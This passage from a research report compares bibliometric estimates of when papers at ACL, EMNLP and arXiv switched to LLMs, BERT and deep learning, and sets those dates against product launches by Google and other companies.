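Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a narrower rule in *LLLMs*. They compiled 90 keywords, including "prompt engineering", and kept papers with at least one of them in the title or abstract. Llama-3.1-70b, an LLM from Meta, then read the remaining abstracts. The second column below gives the shares they report for each conference after the keyword step.

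| Meeting | Mentions language models anywhere in the text | Has an LLM keyword in the title or abstract |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2020 | 35% | |
| EMNLP 2020 | 45% | |
| ACL 2021 | 47% | |
| EMNLP 2021 | 54% | |
| ACL 2022 | 58% | 28% |
| EMNLP 2022 | 69% | 38% |
| ACL 2023 | 74% | 42% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 84% | 56% |
| ACL 2024 | | 77% |
| EMNLP 2024 | | 81% |

The full-text share first passed 50 percent at NAACL in June 2021 (2021.4), with 239 of 477 papers. It slipped to 47 percent at ACL that August and has stayed above half since EMNLP in November. By the keyword rule, interpolating between ACL and EMNLP in 2023 gives a majority date of 2023.8. Llama classified a tenth of the keyword papers from the conferences as not mentioning LLMs. Reducing each share by a tenth moves the date to 2023.9.

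Kostikova and colleagues compared Llama's ratings of 445 papers with human ratings, on a scale from 0 (no mention of LLMs) to 5 (entirely about their limitations). Llama's agreement with the human raters, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.74, close to the 0.75 between the human raters. This mostly tests how well Llama judges the discussion of limitations. On the simpler question of whether a paper mentions LLMs, Llama missed 21 of the 383 papers that did, a recall of 95 percent. All 445 papers had already passed the keyword step, so the comparison doesn't measure how many LLM papers the keywords missed.

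On arXiv, where researchers post preprints, LLM papers were still a minority in early 2025. Kostikova and colleagues covered four of its subject categories: language, machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision. The share of papers that passed their keyword filter was 11 percent in 2022, 20 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in the first quarter of 2025. A further check with Llama removed about a fifth of these. In the language category alone, LLM papers reached around 80 percent by early 2025, close to the figure for the conferences.

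Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, used only a small version of Llama to identify LLM papers from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers at 77 computer science conferences. They report no check of its accuracy. The number of LLM papers rose from 503 in 2019 to 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. By 2024, LLM papers made up more than 60 percent of papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, but Xia and colleagues show the earlier shares only in a chart, so the exact year they became a majority is unclear.

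At the other extreme, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, assigned topic labels using phrases from titles and authors' keywords. They labelled 447 of 4,547 ACL papers from 2025 "large language models", or 10 percent. A paper that uses an LLM to summarise medical records may get a label for summarisation instead. They also counted close variants of a label separately within each conference. Their count rose from 5 papers in 2022, so it shows the timing of the surge well, but the share will probably never reach 50 percent.

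Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, measured how often researchers used LLMs to judge generated text, rather than how often they mentioned LLMs. They used three LLMs to classify conference papers from their full texts. Among 3,334 papers on text generation, the share using LLM judges was below 1 percent before 2023 and 46 percent in 2025, when it overtook the share using human judges. On 110 hand-labelled papers, the classifications had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 1.0. Those error rates would put the true 2025 share at about 39 percent (0.46 × 0.84), but that is probably too low because a later filter removed many of the wrongly marked papers.

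| Counting rule | Majority date | Lag from GPT-3 | Lag from InstructGPT | Lag from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Language model" anywhere in the text | 2021.4 | 1.0 years | −0.8 years | −1.5 years |
| LLM keyword in title or abstract | 2023.8 | 3.4 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| Small Llama model reading title and abstract | 2024 at the latest | | | |
| Topic label "large language models" | None by 2025 | | | |
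| LLM used as a judge of generated text | None by 2025 | | | |

The keyword date, 2023.8, is the best of these estimates for the switch to LLMs. The topic labels miss most papers that use LLMs, and the full-text count measures something else because the meaning of its key term changed.

### "Language model" changed its meaning

In 2020, researchers who wrote "language model" usually meant BERT, but by 2023 they more often meant a GPT model. Zhu and Rzeszotarski measured this by counting the names of specific models in each paper. They used an LLM to find candidate names in titles and abstracts, then checked them by hand, which gave 103 models with 155 spellings. They also grouped each model with those built on it, so RoBERTa counts towards the BERT family.

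Between EMNLP 2020 and EMNLP 2023, the BERT family's share of all mentions of models fell from 55 to 25 percent, while the GPT family's share rose from 5 to 30 percent. The share for recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, fell from 20 to 2 percent. Zhu and Rzeszotarski also compared the mix of models at different meetings, using a score that is 100 percent when two mixes are identical. Pairs of meetings half a year apart usually scored between 71 and 86 percent, and pairs three years apart between 24 and 31 percent.

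Researchers also began to use the general term "language model" more often, though they did not name specific models more often. The average ACL 2020 paper contained the term 4.3 times. If the share of papers using it had grown but the number of uses in each of those papers had stayed the same, the average at EMNLP 2023 would have been about 10. The actual average was about 27. Until 2021 the actual average had stayed within 10 percent of estimates made this way, so the change in usage dates from 2022.

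The old meaning lasted longest in papers that mention language models only in passing. Zhu and Rzeszotarski ranked the papers from each meeting by how often they used the term. In the top quarter, BERT's share of model mentions fell from 56 percent in 2020 to 19 percent in 2023. In the bottom quarter, it stayed above 40 percent and rose slightly. Many of the papers behind the 84 percent figure for EMNLP 2023 may therefore still have been fine-tuning one network per task, the method that LLMs replaced.

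The 2021 majority date is better evidence about the previous switch. It suggests that pretrained language models as a group were used in about half of main-conference papers by the middle of that year, though counting mentions always overstates use somewhat.

Several other studies have the same problem because they define LLMs to include BERT. *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023) lists BERT as a typical LLM and dates the emergence of LLMs to 2018. Xia and colleagues also include BERT, so they found 503 LLM papers in 2019, the year before GPT-3. In *Exploring the Landscape of Natural Language Processing Research*, Schopf, Arabi and Matthes (2023) trained a program to sort the ACL Anthology up to 2022 by subject, with an F1 score of 0.93 on 828 hand-labelled papers. Even if the program sorted nearly every paper correctly, its "language models" category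 includes BERT and began to grow strongly in 2018.

Software engineering researchers made the same switch, although they use the term "LLM" for both the older and newer models. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) covers 177 LLM studies from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. In 2023, 34 percent of the studies used CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on program code, making it the most popular model. By 2025, 13 percent used CodeBERT and 50 percent used GPT-4. LLM studies made up 36.6 percent of the conference's research papers in 2025, 2.4 times the 2023 share. Counting only models that work from instructions would lower the 2023 share much more than the 2025 share, so the use of those models grew even faster.

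### The conferences changed too

The share of one venue's papers that use a method tracks the whole field only if the venue keeps publishing the same part of the field's work. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, tested this condition for language research. Jurgens used an LLM to classify about 142,000 papers from 23 venues, published between 2010 and 2026, by title and abstract, and 63,132 were marked as being on language. Jurgens then took 4,181 researchers who had worked mainly on language between 2015 and 2020 and were still publishing on it afterwards, and compared where each of them published before and after the end of 2020.

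On average, the share of their papers in the main tracks of ACL and its sister conferences fell by 19.2 percentage points. The share in Findings rose by 14.8 points, and the share at general machine-learning venues, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, rose by 8.6 points. Findings is a series the ACL conferences started in 2020 for papers that reviewers considered sound but did not select for the main track.

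The ACL family, including Findings, published 76 to 80 percent of these researchers' work until 2020 and 63 percent in 2025. The share at machine-learning venues rose from about 4 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2025. The 31 percent is somewhat high because the LLM wrongly marked some general machine-learning papers as language papers. Correcting for its error rates gives about 28 percent. In a hand check, its precision was 0.79 at machine-learning venues and 0.94 at ACL venues. The share of newcomers who published most of their first three language papers at ACL venues also fell, from 84 percent of those who started in 2019 to 74 percent of those who started in 2024.

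The move of language papers to machine-learning conferences distorts the LLM share measured at ACL, because the papers that left were not a random sample. Jurgens found that the ACL venues lost share of papers on LLMs, reasoning and LLM efficiency. Suppose language researchers write 100 papers in a year and 50 use LLMs. If 30 of the 100 go to machine-learning conferences and 20 of those use LLMs, the ACL venues are left with 30 LLM papers out of 70, or 43 percent, compared with 50 percent for the whole field.

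In that example, the 7-point shortfall in the ACL share would delay the date of the measured majority by two or three months, because the keyword share rose by 14 points between ACL and EMNLP in 2023. The change in what "language model" means moved that date by more than two years.

Findings papers create another difficulty. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, count only long main-track papers and give 865 for ACL 2024. Kostikova and colleagues give 1,916 for the same meeting, apparently including Findings, and Khanbayov and Kurban give 2,755. Counting only the main track covers a shrinking share of what researchers publish, while adding Findings from 2020 onwards changes the mix of papers partway through the series. Either choice could raise or lower the LLM share, depending on whether Findings papers use LLMs more often than main-track papers.

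Adding ICLR to the count would not solve the problem, because most of its papers are about other subjects. Only 30 percent of its 2024 papers passed Kostikova and colleagues' keyword filter. A fairer denominator would be every paper on language, wherever it appeared, and Jurgens's labels make that count possible.

The decisive results appeared outside ACL's proceedings, with GPT-3 and InstructGPT at NeurIPS and FLAN, Google's first instruction-tuned model, at ICLR. Researchers have a reason to keep moving to machine-learning venues. Jurgens estimates that papers there get 75 to 118 percent more citations than similar papers at ACL venues, though differences in quality could contribute to the gap.

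### Established products

The dates below come from the companies' own announcements, and the lags run from the keyword majority date of 2023.8.

| Product | First launch with an LLM | Majority-to-launch lag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 (2022.9) | −0.9 years |
| Microsoft Bing | February 2023 (2023.1) | −0.7 years |
| Google Search | May 2023 (2023.4) | −0.4 years |
| Google Assistant | February 2024 (2024.1) | 0.3 years |
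| Google Translate | June 2024 (2024.5) | 0.7 years |
| Apple's Siri | December 2024 (2024.9) | 1.1 years |
| Amazon's Alexa | March 2025 (2025.2) | 1.4 years |

Search engines moved first, probably because they could put an LLM's answer beside their existing results. In May 2023 Google launched an experiment that users had to sign up for. A year later it started showing AI Overviews, summaries written by an LLM, to everyone in the United States, and by May 2025 they were available in more than 200 countries and territories. That month it also opened AI Mode, a separate page where an LLM answers the whole query, to all US users. These features sit on top of the ranking system that includes BERT, so they count as a first launch, not a full replacement. Google had used a large multi-task model called MUM in Search in 2021 to recognise different names for Covid vaccines. But it said in 2022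 that MUM did not yet help rank results in general, so 2021 is too early a date for the switch.

In June 2024 Google Translate added 110 languages, bringing its total to 243. By Google's estimate, speakers of the new languages made up only about 8 percent of the world's population. Google wrote that PaLM 2, an LLM, helped Translate learn closely related languages. That could mean that PaLM 2 produced the translations, or that it helped train a smaller model that did. June 2024 is therefore only a possible first launch under the strict rule.

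In December 2025, Google announced that Gemini, its current family of LLMs, was improving text translation between English and almost 20 languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, starting in the United States and India. The LLM rollout, which began in June 2024, had taken 18 months to reach the languages with the most traffic, whereas Google had moved nearly all of Translate to neural networks within 0.9 years of their first launch. The existing system, based partly on the Transformer since 2020, was already good, so Google had less to gain from replacing it quickly.

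In the assistants, LLMs had to replace a working system that people used to control their homes. An LLM can handle requests that the old system could not, but it is slower. It also sometimes invents an answer or picks the wrong command, and a light that fails to turn on is harder to ignore than a mistake in a summary.

Amazon announced Alexa+, which runs on several LLMs, in February 2025 and began giving customers early access at the end of March. In February 2026 it opened the service to everyone in the United States, while most customers elsewhere still used the old Alexa. These dates don't measure how much of Alexa's traffic the new service handled.

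Google began letting Android users replace Google Assistant with Gemini in February 2024. In March 2025 it said it would move most phones to Gemini by the end of that year, and in December it extended the work into 2026. Home speakers began switching only in October 2025, through an early-access programme.

Apple made the smallest initial change. From December 2024, Siri could pass a question to ChatGPT with the user's permission, but Siri's design stayed the same. Apple had promised a more capable Siri that could act on personal information across apps, but in March 2025 it said this would take longer than expected. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that models based on Gemini would power the new version, due that year.

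According to these announcements, Google's move on phones and Apple's new Siri were both due to reach users in 2026. These schedules are weak evidence of full replacement, particularly since both companies had already missed an earlier one. The most reliable dates for the assistants are still their first launches, and the end of the old systems can be dated only to after February 2026.

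## Counting every field on arXiv the same way

Analysts dated the earlier switches using title words for computer vision, contest entries for translation, and abstract keywords for large language models, so part of the difference between fields may come from the counting method. Several teams have instead applied one rule to many fields, mostly using papers from the preprint site arXiv. Their counts show roughly the order in which fields switched, but not when a majority of each field had switched. Even a single rule measures different things in different fields.

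### Nesta's count of deep learning papers

In *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked whether deep learning is a general purpose technology, one that spreads into many industries and sets off further inventions there, as the steam engine did. They took about 134,000 arXiv papers in computer science and the machine-learning branch of statistics and looked up each title in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications, to check whether the paper had also appeared in a journal or at a conference. About 90 percent of the titles matched.

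They then fitted a topic model called CorEx to the abstracts. It gives each word in a topic a weight. Klinger and colleagues used 28 topics and identified two as deep learning, with terms such as "neural network" and "convolutional neural networks". A paper's score on a topic is the sum of the weights of the topic's words that appear in its abstract, with each word counted once:

S = Σ T_i

A paper counts as deep learning if its score on either topic is at least γ × T_max, where T_max is the largest weight in the topic and γ is 0.5. If "neural network" has the largest weight, 0.8, the threshold is 0.4. An abstract then passes if it contains "neural network", or if it contains two weaker terms weighing 0.25 and 0.2. In practice this is a keyword search whose terms and weights come from the data rather than the analyst.

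By this rule, 15,602 papers were on deep learning and 115,587 were not, so deep learning made up 11.9 percent of the total. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of deep learning papers as 15,062, probably because someone swapped two digits, but this changes the share by less than half a percentage point.

The threshold matters much more. Under a stricter one, only 1,604 papers counted, about a tenth as many. The paper gives both thresholds as 0.5, presumably by mistake. Klinger and colleagues looked at random samples from both sets, found them similarly relevant, and kept the larger set. They did not measure precision or recall. They also write that a higher threshold improves recall, but it can't, because a stricter rule can't find papers that a looser one missed.

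The share of deep learning papers rose from 3 percent before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards. The 15 percent figure is an average over several years in which the share was still climbing. Nesta's *Is AI eating software?*, a companion post based on a slightly different set of papers, puts the share at almost 20 percent for 2017 alone. Deep learning papers were therefore far from a majority of computer science papers on arXiv in the year the method took over the main translation contest. This is unsurprising, since computer science also includes cryptography, logic and programming languages.

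### The order of the fields

Authors choose the arXiv categories for their papers, and computer science has 40 categories. According to Nesta, the ten categories that used deep learning most contained a third of all papers but 94.5 percent of the deep learning papers. Nesta classed a category's use as heavy if deep learning made up more than 10 percent of its papers in 2016 and 2017. Computer vision, sound, and language adopted the method fastest. Robotics, information retrieval (the study of search), and graphics adopted it more recently.

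The decisive results came in August 2011 for speech recognition, October 2012 for image classification and August 2016 for translation. The post quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who described the same order, with speech first, then vision, and language and robotics under way. The arXiv counts fit this order but are too coarse to confirm it, because all three early categories had passed 10 percent by 2016 and Nesta published the yearly shares only as charts. Ten percent is also a low threshold, since the text search of CVPR papers found about four times that share in 2015.

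The categories don't match the tasks on which the new method won, either. "Sound" includes music, and "language" includes dozens of tasks besides translation. Language researchers had been using word vectors and neural networks on some of those tasks since about 2013, which helps explain why the category passed 10 percent in 2016, before most authors had time to respond to the translation result. Klinger and colleagues also counted each paper in every category its authors had chosen, an average of 2.8 for deep learning papers. A deep learning paper filed under both vision and machine learning therefore raised the share in both, which makes fields appear to switch closer together in time than they did.

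Klinger and colleagues split the data at 2012 because AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that year. Deep learning's share rose after 2012 in virtually every category. But it would have risen whether a field switched in 2013 or 2017, so the comparison can't show which fields switched first.

In its post, Nesta also notes a bump in 2012 itself and connects it with AlexNet, but AlexNet is unlikely to be the cause because its result came out only in October. The bump could reflect the earlier results in speech, older work on neural networks, or small numbers of papers. In a category with 20 papers a year, each extra paper adds about five percentage points.

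Surprisingly, the "artificial intelligence" category is not on the list of heavy users. Nesta's researchers looked through its papers and found more work on symbolic and probabilistic methods, along with conceptual papers and papers on AI's effects on society. Klinger and colleagues nevertheless list it among the categories with the most deep learning papers. Both can be true, because a large category can contain many deep learning papers even if they are a small share of its total.

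### Diagrams, abstracts and citations

The date of a switch also depends on which part of a paper the analyst counts. Yang and colleagues compared counts of neural network diagrams, mentions in abstracts and citations of landmark papers in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning, vision and language. For comparison, they added computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve, which has little neural network research.

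The three signals began to rise in different years, so a product can appear early or late depending on the signal. Google's photo search, which launched in May 2013, is an example:

| Signal | Start of the rise | Photo search launched |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in abstracts | 2012 | About a year later |
| Citations of AlexNet | 2012 | About a year later |
| Neural network diagrams | 2015 | About two years earlier |
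| Citations of two later networks, VGG and ResNet | 2017 | About four years earlier |

These are the years when the numbers began to climb, not when a method reached a majority, so the gaps are rough. Still, someone could find a signal to support either the claim that industry was ahead of research or the claim that it was behind.

Diagrams, which Yang and colleagues took as the sign of real adoption, are a poor way to compare fields. The study counted tables as figures too, and in 2017 more than half of the figures in language papers fell into a group made up mainly of tables, compared with about 30 percent across computer science. Many language researchers probably trained a neural network and reported only a table of scores. Counting diagrams would therefore miss more neural network papers in language than in vision, and would make language seem to switch later even if both fields had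 changed in the same year.

### Who posts on arXiv

arXiv began in 1991 as a server for physicists, and other fields took it up later. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, report that computer science, mathematics and statistics together made up only 10 percent of arXiv's papers in the early 2000s and about half in 2018. They also found that deep learning papers grew about five times faster on arXiv than in Web of Science, an index of selected journals and conference proceedings. They attribute this partly to arXiv's growing popularity, especially among machine-learning researchers.

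Dividing by all the papers on arXiv corrects for its growth only if every field joins at the same pace. In Nesta's arXiv data, the categories that used deep learning heavily grew from less than 20 percent of papers in 2007 to more than 40 percent a decade later. Suppose deep learning is always 30 percent of the papers in those categories and 1 percent elsewhere. When those categories supply 20 percent of all papers, the overall share is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 percent. When they supply 40 percent, it is 12.6 percent, nearly double, although nobody has changed methods. Calculating the share within each category avoids this problem.

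Raw counts are even harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index (2021) extended Nesta's count to 2019 and found that the number of deep learning papers had grown almost sixfold in five years. In roughly the same period, from 2015 to 2020, the total number of papers in arXiv's AI categories grew 6.3 times, from 5,478 to 34,736. The growth in deep learning papers therefore doesn't show that researchers were switching to deep learning.

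arXiv is not a sample of conference papers either. Klinger and colleagues found that just over 55 percent of the papers at NeurIPS in 2017 were also on arXiv. If authors at other conferences post less often, or only post certain kinds of work, arXiv will give a different share from the proceedings. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that communities and countries may differ in how readily they post. They also dated papers by publication rather than by when authors posted them, which gave up one of arXiv's main advantages, an exact date for each preprint.

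In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as it announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and this may break the series. The cap will change a method's measured share if the authors it limits use that method more or less often than other authors do. For example, if 400 of 1,000 monthly papers use a method and the cap keeps out 100 papers, 60 of which use it, the share falls from 40 to 37.8 percent. The effect will be smaller if co-authors submit the extra papers instead. An analyst should treat October 2026 as a possible break and compare the trend before and after it with the trend in conference papers.

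### Deep learning in other sciences

To count deep learning papers beyond arXiv, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier needed search terms that would work in every science. They trained word vectors on 197,439 arXiv abstracts, grouped words with similar vectors, and took 30 phrases from the group that contained "deep learning". They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science from 1990 to 2018 for these phrases and found 260,459 documents.

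The total depends heavily on the search phrases. Searching for "deep learning" alone finds 15,085 documents, and adding "neural network" raises the number to 219,782. Most of these documents therefore depend on "neural network", and many of the early ones must describe small, shallow networks. Adding broader terms such as "supervised learning" gives 639,317. The papers' growth rate reached about 10 percent around 2005, before deep learning had won any of the contests that made it popular, then fell around 2010 and recovered to 20 percent. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier report that their overall patterns hold when they use only phrases containing "deep".

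Even with the broad search, the shares were tiny in 2018:

| Area in Web of Science | Share of papers, 2018 | Growth of the share since 2017 | Year of a majority if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, including computer science | 2.6% | 18% | 2040 |
| Physical sciences | 1.02% | 42% | 2031 |
| Life sciences and biomedicine | 0.3% | 47% | 2033 |

The last column extends each trend along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, but it is not a forecast. It puts the area that includes computer science last, which is a good reason to distrust it, and most biology may never need a neural network. The majority date is the wrong measure for a tool that many sciences use without depending on it.

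A better sign of adoption is where the papers appear. In the early 1990s, about 70 percent of deep learning papers in the life sciences came out in journals or proceedings that Web of Science also classed as computer science. By 2018, about 20 percent did. Biologists and medical researchers had started to publish this work in their own journals, though it was still rare there.

Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse in the Scientific Process*, found a far higher share. Of 6,956 candidate papers in the natural sciences, 4,656 (67 percent) used deep learning. But they had picked the candidates by searching journals from four publishers for phrases such as "deep learning" and "pre-trained model", so the 67 percent is closer to the precision of a keyword search than to the share of scientists who use the method. The search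 was also loose enough to return a paper about whales and deep-water trawlers, presumably because of the word "deep".

They also write that papers without deep learning outnumber those with it in every year. That can't be true of the same papers if two-thirds of them use deep learning overall. The yearly statement may refer to a larger set of papers, or it may be left over from an earlier version of the study, in which 1,432 of 4,384 candidates (33 percent) used deep learning. Between the two versions, the researchers also changed the language model that classified the papers, so the jump from 33 to 67 percent is not evidence of growth.

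Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) ran the broadest search, in *From inference to prediction*. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open index of research, for 255 machine-learning terms and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. These made up 15 percent of all papers in computer science, 6 percent in engineering and 3 percent in medicine. The terms included logistic and linear regression, standard statistical methods much older than machine learning. Logistic regression was the most frequent term, appearing in 11 percent of the publications, which means much of what the search counted as machine learning in medicine is ordinary statistics.

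Their single rule also needed exceptions. They didn't count "neural network" in neuroscience, where it can mean a network of real neurons, or "GPT" in pharmacology, where it is a liver enzyme.

Méndez Isla and colleagues describe two waves. Deep learning spread from 2015 to 2021, led by convolutional networks, whose share then levelled off and fell. Terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" grew fastest from 2022. These dates agree with the switch in language research, where papers with LLM keywords became the majority in 2023.

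Their further claim, that these methods are displacing regression in medicine and the social sciences, is less secure. A paper that names four techniques adds a quarter to the count for each, so regression's share falls if authors start listing more methods. To check whether the decline was real, Méndez Isla and colleagues divided the growth of a technique's share among machine-learning papers by the growth of the whole domain's output. This test is too strict. Suppose medical papers grow by 5 percent a year, machine-learning papers in medicine by 20 percent and papers using logistic regression by 10 percent. The ratio is (1.10/1.20)/1.05 = 0.87, which counts as slower growth than medicine as a whole, although logistic regression papers are growing twice as fast.

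## What the cases have in common and where they differ

We can date nine switches of method at least roughly. The table gives dates in decimal years and lags in years. It lists the earliest and latest candidates for the decisive result, though the earliest is sometimes only the first important paper on a new method that had not yet beaten the best old method. The first LLM launch is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the other eight launches are Google's.

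| Switch | Decisive result | Majority date and counting rule | First launch | Full replacement | Result to majority | Result to launch | Majority to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation | 1988.6 to 2002.5 | 1995.6, corpus-based papers at ACL | 2006.3 | 2007.8 | −6.9 to 7.0 | 3.8 to 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Deep networks in speech recognition | 2009.9 to 2011.7 | By 2015.7, acoustic modelling papers at Interspeech | 2012.6 | 2015 | 5.8 at most | 0.9 to 2.7 | −3.1 to 0 |
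| Neural speech synthesis | 2016.7 to 2018 or later | 2016 to 2019, Blizzard Challenge entries | 2017.8 | Not complete | 3 at most | 1.1 at most | −2 to 1 |
| Deep learning in vision | 2012.8 | 2014.5 to 2018.5, CVPR papers by title, text or task | 2013.4 | No old system | 1.7 to 5.7 | 0.6 | −5.1 to −1.1 |
| Neural translation | 2014.7 to 2016.6 | 2017.0 to 2017.3, WMT system papers | 2016.7 | 2017.6 | 0.4 to 2.6 | 0.1 to 2.0 | −0.6 to −0.3 |
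| Transformers in translation | 2017.4 | By 2018.8, WMT teams | 2020.4 | Not known | 1.4 at most | 3.0 at most | About 1.6 |
| First neural networks in language processing | 2008.5 to 2014.7 | 2015.5 to 2017.5, estimate from several counts | 2015 | Not by early 2025 | 0.8 to 9.0 | 1 to 7 | −2.5 to 0.5 |
| BERT and other pretrained models | 2018.1 to 2018.8 | 2021.4, "language model" in full text at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL | 2019.8 | Not by early 2025 | 2.6 to 3.3 | 1.0 to 1.7 | −1.6 |
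| LLMs | 2020.4 to 2022.9 | 2023.8, keyword in title or abstract at ACL and EMNLP | 2022.9 | Not by early 2026 | 0.9 to 3.4 | 0 to 2.5 | −0.9 |

Some of these lags, especially the one for statistical translation, depend far more on which result is treated as decisive than on any error in counting papers. The majority dates also come from different counting rules, so a one-year difference between two of them means little.

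### Papers or products first

In speech recognition, vision, neural translation, pretrained models and LLMs, companies launched a product using the new method before researchers settled on it, or very probably did. Researchers settled on the method first in statistical translation and in the move to Transformers in translation, although the 10.7-year gap for statistical translation is measured between a whole conference and a single product. The order is unclear for speech synthesis and for the first neural networks in language processing.

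In speech recognition, the public may have had the new method slightly earlier than Google's date suggests. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) announced on 14 June 2012, seven weeks before Google's announcement, that Microsoft was updating its Audio Video Indexing Service with the networks from the Switchboard paper. Knies called it the first commercial product to use a deep-network recogniser but gave no number of users, so Google's phones are still the safer example of a widely used product.

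Comparing first launches with majority dates makes companies look faster, because it compares the fastest company with the typical research group. Suppose ten companies and a thousand research groups each adopt a method independently, with the same constant chance of switching at any moment and an average wait of three years. Half the research groups will have switched after 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.1 years, while the first company will launch after 3/10 = 0.3 years on average. The majority-to-launch lag is −1.8 years, even though companies in this example are no faster than research groups.

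Comparing the typical researcher with the typical company would be fairer. Of the seven LLM products with known launch dates, the middle one is Google Assistant, which came 0.3 years after the majority, so the order reverses when the typical product replaces the first one. The order stays the same for neural translation, where the four companies with at least rough launch dates (Baidu, Google, Microsoft and Facebook) have a median date of October 2016, a few months before the majority at WMT.

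A fast company can offer a new method to some users before most researchers adopt it, but in none of these cases did a company clearly finish replacing the old method before then. Google finished replacing its translation systems in 2007 and 2017, both times after most papers had switched. In speech recognition, the two dates are too close to tell which came first. In search and voice assistants, companies still used the old methods years after most papers had switched.

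### Whether the lags are getting shorter

Some of the figures suggest that researchers now switch methods faster. Deep learning reached a majority at CVPR about three years after the result that was probably the decisive one. Measured the same way, pretrained models took 2.6 years at the language conferences, and LLMs took 1.6. Corpus-based work grew more slowly in the 1990s, taking about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent on a fitted curve.

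This decline depends on starting the LLM case with InstructGPT. Starting with GPT-3 makes the lag 3.4 years, longer than for pretrained models.

The launch lags don't support a steady trend either. Using the best candidate in each case, and DeepMind's own test for speech synthesis, the result-to-launch lags in order of the decisive result are:

- statistical translation, 3.8 years
- speech recognition, 0.9 years
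- photo search, 0.6 years
- neural translation, 0.1 years
- speech synthesis, 1.1 years
- Transformers in translation, 3.0 years
- BERT, 1.0 years
- ChatGPT, 0.7 years

A straight line fitted to all eight falls by about 0.13 years per year. Without statistical translation, the line rises by about 0.03 years per year, which is effectively flat. The whole trend therefore rests on one case from 2002. (The first neural networks in language processing have no best candidate, so the list leaves them out.)

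Full replacement hasn't become faster either. Google took 1.5 years to move Translate from rules to statistics, about three years to replace the old method in all its speech products, and 0.9 years to make Translate neural. More than five years after first launching BERT in search, it still had not fully replaced its older methods.

Nearly all the launches were Google's, so the lags mostly describe one company, which itself changed over the period. It set up Google Brain, its deep learning group, in 2011 and hired leading academics to run it. Choosing another company can change a lag by a year or more, as using Baidu's own date for neural translation would.

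The later switches were also smaller changes. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) follows an earlier Stanford report in describing two waves. Around 2015, deep learning pushed other methods aside in vision and language. Transformers then replaced other kinds of neural network. A researcher who moved from LSTMs to BERT in 2019 could keep the same graphics cards and software and much of the same training, while one who moved from hand-written grammars to statistics in 1990 had to learn a different subject. We therefore can't infer from the short lags between neural methods how long a switch to something quite different would take.

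Hindsight is a bigger problem. Every switch in the table succeeded, and analysts chose the decisive results after they knew the outcome. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work on neural translation from 1997, about 19 years before the method reached Google's users. Statistical translation took 17.7 years from IBM's first paper, so the apparent speed-up disappears when both methods are measured from an early paper. In speech recognition, the first proofs of concept for neural networks date from the late 1980s, more than 20 years before the launch.

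The table also leaves out methods that were widely adopted for a while and then replaced. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe support vector machines spreading quickly through machine learning in the mid-1990s, followed by a family of Bayesian models in the 2000s. People working on those methods at the time could reasonably have called each a decisive switch.

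Slow recent switches are missing from these cases, just as slow recent terms were missing from the averages that Zhang and colleagues calculated. If lags had always been spread evenly between zero and ten years, a list of completed switches made at the end of 2026 could include every method from 2005, with an average lag of five years. It could include methods from the end of 2020 only if their lags were under six years, and those would average three. The average lag would appear to shrink by two years even though the speed of switching had not changed.

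### Replacing one part or the whole system

A new method that fits into one slot of an existing system ought to spread faster than one that requires a new system. The products below differ in how much their engineers had to replace:

| Product | What the engineers changed | Result to launch | Launch to full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's speech recogniser, 2012 | The part that scores sounds | 0.9 years | About 3 years |
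| Photo search, 2013 | Nothing to replace | 0.6 years | None |
| Google Translate, 2016 | Almost everything | 0.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Google Search with BERT, 2019 | One added scoring stage | 1.0 years | More than 5 years |
| Google Translate, 2020 | The encoder | 3.0 years at most | Not known |

Translation is the main evidence against the claim. Google replaced nearly the whole system, yet it launched sooner after the decisive result than it had in speech, and finished sooner. This comparison is a little unfair because Google had started the translation project almost a year before the WMT result, but development also took less time in translation. Microsoft speech researchers Dong Yu and Frank Seide began working together after Yu presented early results to Seide's laboratory in October 2010, and their recogniser reached customers 20 months later. Google's translation team needed 12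 to 13 months, although the speech researchers spent part of their time showing that the method worked.

Replacing one part of a system helps most when that part limits quality, as the Gaussian mixtures did in speech recognition. In speech synthesis the vocoder was the limit, so the 2013 systems that replaced a different part had little or no commercial use.

Replacing one part of a system also helps when the new method is too slow to do the whole job, as with BERT in Search and the Transformer encoder in Translate. Google could launch both earlier than if it had waited until the new method was fast enough to do everything.

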